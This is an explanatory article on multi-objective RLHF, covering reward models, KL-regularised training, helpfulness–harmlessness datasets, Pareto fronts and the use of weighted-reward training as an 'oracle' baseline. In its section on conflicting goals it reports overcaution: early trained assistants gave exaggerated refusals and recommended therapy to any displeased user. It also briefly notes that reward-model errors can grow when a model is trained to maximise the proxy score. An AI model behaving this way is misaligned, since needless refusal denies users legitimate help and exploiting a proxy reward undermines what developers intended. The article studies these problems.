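# Multi-objective RLHF as an oracle baseline for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

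## Training a model to be helpful and harmless

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A developer takes a model that can already answer questions, collects human comparisons between pairs of responses, trains a second model to predict those comparisons, and then trains the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. ChatGPT made the method famous in late 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages developers now use to finish a model, and the one that handles preferences too subtle to quantify easily.

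Developers want an assistant to be helpful (it does what the user asked) and harmless (it does not produce or assist with something damaging). Single-objective RLHF combines both qualities into one score per response. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) scores each quality with a separate model and usually trains on a weighted sum of the scores. Because MORLHF trains a model directly for each chosen weighting, researchers often use its results as the reference, or "oracle", for judging balancing methods that need less compute. MORLHF uses most of the same techniques as single-objective RLHF and shares some of its weaknesses.

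### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a comparison: a prompt $x$, two responses, and an annotator's choice between them. Training needs a number for each response, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

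$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to an existing language model, which turns its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word) into a single number. They then adjust the parameters $\phi$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

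$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

Only differences between reward model scores are meaningful. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. With two reward models, a one-point lead predicts that annotators would pick the better response equally often under each, but the two leads may not matter equally. The score is also only a proxy reward for a human judgement that nobody has made about that particular response, and its errors can grow once a model is trained to maximize it.

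### Raising the score without straying too far

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability for every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

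The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It penalizes the policy for making responses much more probable than they were at the start. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the responses varied, and it prevents training from raising the reward model's score so far that quality falls. Both that paper and *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) use this objective and replace the single reward with a weighted sum to get MORLHF.

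What $\beta$ does is easiest to see from the exact solution, which has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If two responses start out equally probable and differ by one point of reward, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as probable as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta = 0.1$.

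Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so training has to approach it by trial and error. The usual algorithm in the MORLHF comparisons of 2023 and 2024 is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and the KL charge comes off token by token. A value model, a further network of about the policy's size, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between the reward that followed and the prediction is the token's advantage, $A$. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. To keep each update small, PPO takes the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one and maximises

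$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good token that has already become 20% more probable gets no further push from that batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. That model takes a lot of memory, and because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train it to predict well at all the earlier ones. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*) and measures each against the rest:

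$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage. If four responses score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 20, 40, 40 and 60 would give the same advantages. With one reward, this loss of scale mainly changes the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty, which GRPO moves from the reward to the loss. With several rewards, it also matters whether one standardises them before or after adding them. GRPO was first used on mathematics problems, but Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, use it to train four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness.

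The value of $\beta$ varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. The two values are not directly comparable because the rewards have different scales. Lambert reports that many developers have removed the penalty when training models to reason, though Karouzos and Aletras keep it.

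### Where the two goals conflict

For most requests, such as a recipe or a bug fix, the same response is best for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two goals conflict when the user asks for something harmful. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A detailed and accurate procedure would count as both helpful and extremely harmful.

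Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured this conflict in 2022. Crowdworkers held conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response, which was then treated as the worse of the two. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of the two kinds of data, each totalling 42,000 comparisons, and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

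A reward model trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind. Accuracy that low means the two datasets conflict rather than being unrelated, because features of preferred responses in one tend to be features of rejected responses in the other.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict only partly. Reward models trained on a mixture of data for the two goals learned both, and larger models did so better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness part of the loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. A second goal can also be added without conflict, as when mixing in comparisons of summaries did not make their large reward models worse. Some of the conflict probably also comes from the prompts, since the red-teaming conversations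 were full of requests that an assistant should refuse and the helpfulness conversations were not.

The conflict also appeared in the trained policies. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. On a red-team prompt, replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and the model only has to recognise that the request is harmful. A helpful answer requires knowledge and differs from prompt to prompt. The harmlessness score therefore rose to the top of the range found in the data while the helpfulness score still had room to grow, which produced an assistant that was hard to provoke into harmful replies but not very useful.

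An assistant could do better than flatly refuse a harmful request by explaining what is wrong with it and perhaps talking the user out of it, which the Anthropic team called "hostage negotiation". Their data could hardly teach this, because workers had picked the more harmful response at every turn, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but seldom what a sophisticated reply would look like. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which is a rough way of setting the weight on helpfulness by hand.

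### What the datasets record

Three public datasets recur in work on this trade-off, and their labels do not record the same thing.

HH-RLHF is the public release of the Anthropic comparisons. Bai and colleagues describe about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Workers judged each pair of responses on only one of the two, and largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Scoring the same response on both therefore requires reward models. When Yang and colleagues plotted such scores, the responses clustered in the middle, and few scored near the best available on both.

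In BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, annotators ranked the same responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The prompts come from red-teaming, and the responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before ranking, annotators marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The larger release has about 362,000 comparisons of each kind. Annotators agreed with one another 82% of the time on the safety label, but only 62% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking always places a response that is safe in all 14 categories above an unsafe one, so a bare refusal outranks any unsafe answer, however informative.

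The successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), widened the scheme to 19 harm categories and added three levels of severity, from minor harm that a person recovers from unaided to widespread harm that calls for a national or international response. The dataset has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Some comparisons are dual, with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness, and others are single, with one overall verdict from an annotator who weighed the two.

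A model based on Llama 2 improved more when trained on dual labels than on single ones. With dual labels, it beat its untrained version 87.4% of the time on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness, compared with 84.3% and 88.6% with single labels. However, the single-label training used ordinary RLHF, while the dual-label training used a version with a safety constraint, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels alone.

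A related project at Peking University used such data to train two 7-billion-parameter scoring models, called Beaver, that many later papers use as graders. The reward model scores helpfulness, where higher is better, and the cost model scores harm, where lower is better, so papers flip the sign of the cost before plotting it. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, a cost of −4.71 appears as a harmlessness of 4.71. Both models were trained on the training split of PKU-SafeRLHF, as *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) notes, and papers often use them to score responses to prompts from its test split.

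### Comparing models on two scores

When models are scored on both helpfulness and harmlessness, some pairs can't be ranked by their scores alone, because each model is better on one objective. The standard way to compare them is dominance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) defines one solution as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A solution that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all such solutions make up the Pareto front.

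Suppose four models have these average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A (1, 5), B (3, 4), C (5, 1) and D (2, 3). B dominates D because it is better on both counts. None of the four dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front of the group. Going from A to B gains two points of helpfulness and loses one point of harmlessness, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wants. The front among all models that could be trained may be different, and nobody knows it for any realistic problem.

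Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number, the area that the models dominate above a reference point (a volume, with three or more objectives). The reference point is usually a poor result on both scores. If it is (0, 0), each model covers the rectangle between itself and the origin, and overlaps count once. A, B and C together cover 5 + 8 + 2 = 15. D adds nothing, while a new model at (4, 3) would add 2.

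The choice of reference point can change which set of models scores higher. With the reference point at (0, 0), a single model at (4, 4) covers 16 and the trio covers 15. With it at (−1, −1), the single model covers 25 and the trio covers 26. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) raises another problem with hypervolume. A model in a dent in the front increases the hypervolume, but a user who values a weighted sum of the scores would never need that model, because some model outside the dent always does at least as well.

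Most papers in this literature treat a higher hypervolume as better, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) and Karouzos and Aletras do. But some report hypervolume so that lower is better, which would be the case if they measured the area that a front leaves uncovered below some ideal point. Readers need to know both the convention and the reference point to interpret a table of hypervolumes.

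## How training against several weighted rewards works

MORLHF builds a front one model at a time. A developer chooses weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, trains a model with them, then returns to the same starting model and trains again with different weights. Each run is ordinary RLHF with one extra step that combines several scores into one.

### One run, step by step

With $n$ objectives, a response gets a reward vector $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$, one score from each reward model. The objective weights $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ are non-negative and sum to one. The run looks for the policy that maximises

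$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\right], \qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, write the method this way, with $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ in place of the single reward. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a run goes like this:

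1. Fit two reward models, one on comparisons for helpfulness and one on comparisons for harmlessness. They stay frozen from here on, so later runs can reuse them.
2. Fix the objective weights, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
3. Sample responses from the current policy for a batch of prompts.
4. Score every response with both reward models. Suppose one response gets 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness.
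5. Take the weighted sum: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.
6. Subtract the KL penalty. If the policy now makes this response about 20 times as probable as the reference policy does, the logarithm of that ratio is 3. With β at 0.1 the charge is 0.3, which leaves 0.8.
7. Update the policy with PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm, and go back to step 3.

After step 5, the algorithm uses one number per response, regardless of which score contributed more to it. A response that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 2.5 for harmlessness also has a weighted total of 1.1, so it gets the same reward as the first response before the KL penalty.

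Implementations vary. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one small model that outputs four scores (politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety) instead of four separate reward models, and it drops the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each of Meta's three reward models its own set of prompts, with adversarial prompts for safety and ordinary instructions for helpfulness. The objective weights then balance one task against another rather than two scores of the same response.

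*Llama 2* (2023) describes an earlier Meta chat model that was trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety but no objective weights. The reward was the safety score alone if the prompt was tagged for risky content or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score alone otherwise. Under this rule, a large gain in helpfulness never offsets a small loss in safety. The developer sets the balance through the tags and the threshold.

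### From one run to a front

Each run produces one model, which is one point on a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness. The developer repeats the run for a grid of objective weights to get a front. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting set of models an empirical front because it only approximates the true one.

With two objectives, the helpfulness weight determines the harmlessness weight, so the grid is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used eleven of them (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for each. The same spacing with three objectives would require 66 runs, which is why the method takes a lot of compute.

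Lee and colleagues give the standard argument for why these models should lie on the Pareto front. If both objective weights are positive and a run has found the policy with the highest weighted sum, no other policy can do better on one objective and no worse on the other, because its weighted sum would be higher. The argument is weaker at the ends of the grid, where one weight is zero. If the harmlessness weight is zero, two equally helpful policies get the same weighted sum even when one is needlessly harmful.

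The KL penalty also limits the argument to policies equally close to the reference policy. None of these can beat the trained policy on one objective without doing worse on the other, but a policy further from the reference might beat it on both.

A company that needs only one model can test a much smaller grid of weights around the setting it already prefers. Han and colleagues kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety and added a third reward, the predicted chance that a user marks the response with a heart emoji. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the third weight at 0, 0.1 and 0.3, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. Compared with the version at 0, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% at 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The average helpfulness score fell more at 0.3 than at 0.1, while the safety score fell by about the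 same amount at both. They thought 0.1 gave the better balance.

### Origins in multi-objective reinforcement learning

The idea is older than language models. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe problems in which an agent gets a vector of rewards at every step, such as a traffic system that should cut delays and also let more cars through. Linear scalarisation turns such a problem into an ordinary one, because a weighted sum can move inside a total and inside an average:

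$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, \mathbf{r}_k\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_k)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_k$ is the reward vector at step $k$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Weighting the long-run totals (left) is equivalent to weighting the reward at each step (right), so any single-reward algorithm can be used. Nonlinear combinations of rewards generally lack this property.

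If the objective weights are known in advance, one training run is enough. Roijers and colleagues give two reasons to want a set of policies instead. First, the weights may become known only later. In their example, a transport authority balances commuters' time against pollution credits whose price changes daily. Making a new plan every morning is too slow, so the authority computes in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for each price. Second, people may be unable to state their weights at all, since choosing among finished alternatives is much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

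A coverage set contains a best policy for every possible weighting of the rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that when the rewards are combined as a weighted sum, this set can be much smaller than the full set of undominated policies. The policies that MORLHF trains on its grid of weightings are a finite sample of such a set.

In 2022 Glaese and colleagues applied the method to language models by training a dialogue agent on the sum of a human preference score and a rule-following score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, then deliberately varied the weights on the objectives. Their model answered questions from supplied passages, and they trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error. It received a relevance reward after roughly each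 clause, a factual accuracy reward after each sentence, and a completeness reward at the end of the response. PPO then maximised the weighted sum of these rewards minus a KL penalty on each token.

The default objective weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. They sum to 1.1, which is not a problem because multiplying all the weights by 1.1 is the same as dividing β by 1.1. Wu and colleagues then changed only the relevance weight and retrained.

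| Relevance weight | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

Changing the relevance weight by 0.1 moved all three scores. Answers were about a third shorter at a weight of 0.4 than at 0.2, because a high relevance weight discourages background detail that an answer often needs to be complete. In a separate test without the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer and the model copied large parts of the passages. The scores came from the reward models, but when Wu and colleagues read 30 examples by hand, 24 followed the same pattern.

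In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) describe training against weighted rewards as a way to map the whole front of trade-offs between the rewards. A developer first trains one model for each of many weightings, then, once a user's preference is known, picks the model that does best on it. The researchers did this for news summaries with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two reward models, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They argued that the weightings have to be closely spaced, because small changes in preference can change the best policy a lot. This grid of runs was the baseline for their own method, which needs less compute. For some tasks they had only enough compute for the run at equal weights.

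### The policy that a perfect run would reach

MORLHF has the same kind of exact solution as single-objective RLHF, and the derivation is short. For a given prompt $x$, define the policy

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the weighted reward:

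$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$$

Now put this into the training objective. The reference policy cancels, and what any policy $\pi$ earns on the prompt comes to

$$\beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy is identical to $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$. So $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$.

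The formula only multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its rewards.

The solutions for different objective weights are also closely related. Write $\pi_i$ for the best policy when objective $i$ has all the weight. Since the weights sum to one,

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

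Every point of the ideal front is therefore a weighted geometric average of the policies at its two ends, so two perfect training runs would in principle determine every other point. But nobody can compute this average directly, just as nobody can directly compute the single-objective solution.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a user asks something risky and the model has only three possible responses: a refusal, a guarded answer that helps but leaves out the dangerous part, and an unguarded answer. Their rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are (−1, 2), (1, 1) and (2, −2). The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 1.

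At equal objective weights, the weighted sums are 0.5, 1 and 0, and their exponentials are 1.65, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying the exponentials by the reference probabilities gives 0.33, 0.82 and 0.50. Dividing these products by their total, 1.65, gives the new probabilities. The table shows this case and two others.

| Helpfulness weight | Refusal | Guarded answer | Unguarded answer | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
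|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.67 | −1.16 |

The last two columns show the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers harmlessness by about 1.2 points for each point of helpfulness gained, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers harmlessness by about 1.9 points for each point gained. At equal weights, training makes the model less helpful than it was at the start, because the reference policy already gave the unguarded answer half the time.

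A policy that always gave the guarded answer would average 1 on both objectives, higher than the equal-weights policy on each. The KL penalty rules out this policy because it is too far from the reference policy. If β is lowered from 1 to 0.1, the equal-weights policy gives the guarded answer 99.5% of the time and averages 0.99 and 1.00 on the two objectives. The front that MORLHF traces therefore depends on β as well as on the reward models.

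### Why an objective weight needs a reward scale

If every harmlessness score is tripled while the helpfulness scores stay the same and β stays at 1, the three responses keep the same harmlessness ranking, but their probabilities become 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01. The unguarded answer is now very unlikely, even though the developer still weights both objectives equally.

With weights of 0.5 on the helpfulness score h and the harmlessness score s, tripling s makes the combined reward 0.5h + 1.5s, which equals 2(0.25h + 0.75s). Tripling the harmlessness scores therefore had the same effect as changing the weights to 0.25 and 0.75 and halving β. A weight of 0.5 is meaningful only once the scales of the rewards are fixed.

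Roijers and colleagues define an objective's weight as the amount that one unit of the objective adds to the total. This works well in their example of a mine, where the units are kilos of different minerals and the weights are market prices. Helpfulness has no such unit. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores responses on a definite scale, but that scale reflects how predictably annotators chose. If they choose more predictably on harmlessness than on helpfulness, the harmlessness scores will tend to spread more widely, and harmlessness will count for more in the sum even if nobody considers it more important.

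Rewards that don't come from comparisons differ in scale too. Wu and colleagues gave one point for each relevant clause and subtracted one for each irrelevant clause, but gave the completeness reward only once per answer. Ten relevant clauses were therefore worth 3 points at a weight of 0.3, before any discounting.

Developers usually deal with this by normalising the rewards, and there are several ways to do it:

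- **Standardising** subtracts a reward's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that one unit becomes one standard deviation. *Llama 2* did this to its combined score, after undoing the squashing function that had kept it between 0 and 1. The aim was to steady training and keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.
- **Squashing** forces every score into the same range. Li and colleagues passed their four scores through a sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and then added them with equal weights. This compresses the extremes: a rise from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 after squashing, and a rise from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10.
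- **Ranking** replaces a score with roughly the share of other responses in the batch that it beats. Lee and colleagues used a smoothed version to decide which weightings their own method should practise on, though they trained the policy itself on the raw rewards.

Normalising makes the scales comparable, but it doesn't determine how much of one objective to trade for the other. In the three-response example, the standard deviations under the reference policy are 1.14 for helpfulness and 1.73 for harmlessness. Dividing by them would undo the tripling, but it would also make "equal" objective weights correspond to about 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.40 for harmlessness on the original scores. Runs reported at 0.5 in two different papers may therefore have been trained for quite different trade-offs, unless they used the same reward models and normalisation.

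### Combining rewards or combining advantages

Step 5 takes a weighted sum of the rewards. A developer can instead keep the objectives separate, compute an advantage for each, and take the weighted sum of the advantages just before the update.

With PPO, combining the rewards before estimating advantages is nearly equivalent to combining the advantages afterwards. Lee and colleagues estimate a separate advantage for each objective, then add them using the objective weights. They use generalised advantage estimation, a standard formula that computes advantages from rewards and the value model's predictions. Because the formula is linear, combining the rewards first would give the same result if the predicted value of the combined reward equalled the weighted sum of the separate predictions. The two methods can still differ in how well the value model learns, and Roijers and colleagues note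 that separate values for each objective may be easier to estimate than the value of their sum.

With GRPO, it matters whether rewards are combined before or after normalization, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Combining them first means using $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ as the single reward in GRPO's formula.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalising each reward within the group first:

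$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

They then standardise the result across the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

Suppose a group contains each of the three responses from the example once, with equal objective weights. These are the advantages before the batch step:

| Method | Refusal | Guarded answer | Unguarded answer |
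|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards combined first | 0.00 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Rewards combined first, harmlessness tripled | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Advantages combined | −0.18 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Advantages combined, harmlessness tripled | −0.18 | 0.33 | −0.15 |

When the rewards are combined first, tripling the harmlessness scores moves the refusal from second place to first. Combining the advantages instead removes this dependence on scale. For this reason, other researchers adopted GDPO for tasks with several automatic rewards. Examples from 2026 include *Decomposer*, on turning music into programs, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*.

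But combining advantages also changes what the objective weights mean. On the original scores, the refusal has a higher weighted sum than the unguarded answer (0.5 against 0), yet in the third row it has a slightly lower advantage. Dividing by each reward's standard deviation in this group has shifted the balance towards helpfulness. The standard deviations, and therefore the balance, vary from prompt to prompt, so no single $\mathbf{w}$ describes the whole run, and the closed-form solution above is no longer its target. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly describes GDPO as still a form of implicit reward weighting.

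The other argument for combining advantages is that it keeps more information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that if rewards are combined first, two responses in a group with the same weighted sum get the same advantage, however different their individual scores. This is a drawback only if the objective weights are a rough guess, because a developer who means them literally has already decided that the two responses are equally good.

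Liu and colleagues give a stronger example, with two rewards that are each 0 or 1 and a group of two responses, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. The weighted sums differ between these two cases, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO gives the response twice as much advantage for earning both rewards as for earning one.

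Objective weights may not have the intended effect even when the rewards are well scaled. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one almost regardless of the weights. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold. They tested it on tool use, mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but it doesn't apply as well to assistants. Bai and colleagues found harmlessness easier to learn than helpfulness, so the same rule would give a refusal no credit for harmlessness unless it was also helpful, even when refusing was right.

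## What it means to call this method an oracle

In machine learning experiments, an oracle is usually a method that is given information the other methods lack. For MORLHF, that information is the objective weights that the evaluation will use. Knowing these weights in advance is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible result, and "oracle" implies a stronger claim in some papers than in others.

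### A model trained for the test weights

Suppose an evaluation will weight helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3. The per-weighting oracle is the model trained with exactly those weights throughout, using the same reward models, reference policy and prompts as the models it is compared with. For a grid of eleven weightings, the oracle is a set of eleven models, and each serves as the oracle only for the weighting it was trained on.

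Competing methods have to cover the same weighting and all the others. Rewarded soups, proposed by Rame and colleagues, trains one model per reward and then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the objective weights. A conditioned policy takes the weights as part of its prompt and divides its training among many weightings.

The dedicated model should outperform a conditioned policy at its own weighting, because in principle it can learn to do whatever the conditioned policy does there, and all of its updates are for that weighting. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that a single model trained evenly across all weightings often does worse at a particular weighting, such as equal weights, than a model trained for that weighting alone.

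To see what the advantage does not guarantee, write $\mathbf{J}(\pi)$ for the list of average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns. Lee and colleagues define the best achievable result at weights $\mathbf{w}$ as

$$V^*(\mathbf{w}) = \sup_{\pi}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over every policy that the model could represent. If $\hat\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the policy that the training run actually produced, then

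$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\hat\pi_{\mathbf{w}}) \;\le\; V^*(\mathbf{w})$$

Knowing $\mathbf{w}$ in advance doesn't turn this inequality into an equality. The run still has to find the best policy.

*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026), on models that interact with partners of unknown type, draws the same distinction. In one task, there are few enough possible moves to check them all, so the oracle's result is exact. In another, the oracle knows the partner's type but writes a free-form reply in a single attempt, and the paper notes that it is "not a strict upper bound". MORLHF is this weaker kind of oracle.

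### How the label spread

Rame and colleagues (2023) reserved the word "oracle" for the policy that maximises the weighted reward on test prompts. They wanted to compare rewarded soups with this policy, but neither it nor the true Pareto front is known for real tasks. They therefore used MORLHF models, trained on the training prompts with the same reward weights, as a stand-in for the oracle.

They also pointed out that a front only makes sense relative to a training procedure. A better starting model, algorithm, dataset or settings could improve every point on it, so they kept all of these fixed when comparing the two methods. They warned that training with exactly the right weights on the objectives can still give poor results, because the objectives may pull the parameters in conflicting directions or vary on different scales.

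Later papers gave the label to MORLHF itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, write of "Oracle MORLHF", although they also use "oracle" for something much stronger. In a toy problem, they replace the language model with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the reward models with two formulas:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

At equal weights, calculus gives the exact optimum, (2, −0.6), with a weighted score of −2.60. Rewarded soups averages the two single-reward optima, (1, 1) and (3, −1), and gets (2, 0), which scores −3.50. Xie and colleagues' method instead averages solutions trained at weights of 0.4/0.6 and 0.6/0.4, and comes within about 0.001 of the optimum. No method can beat the oracle in this problem, because the oracle is the exact optimum. In their language model experiments, however, the oracle is a training run, and they report that their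 method beat it on two of three trade-offs.

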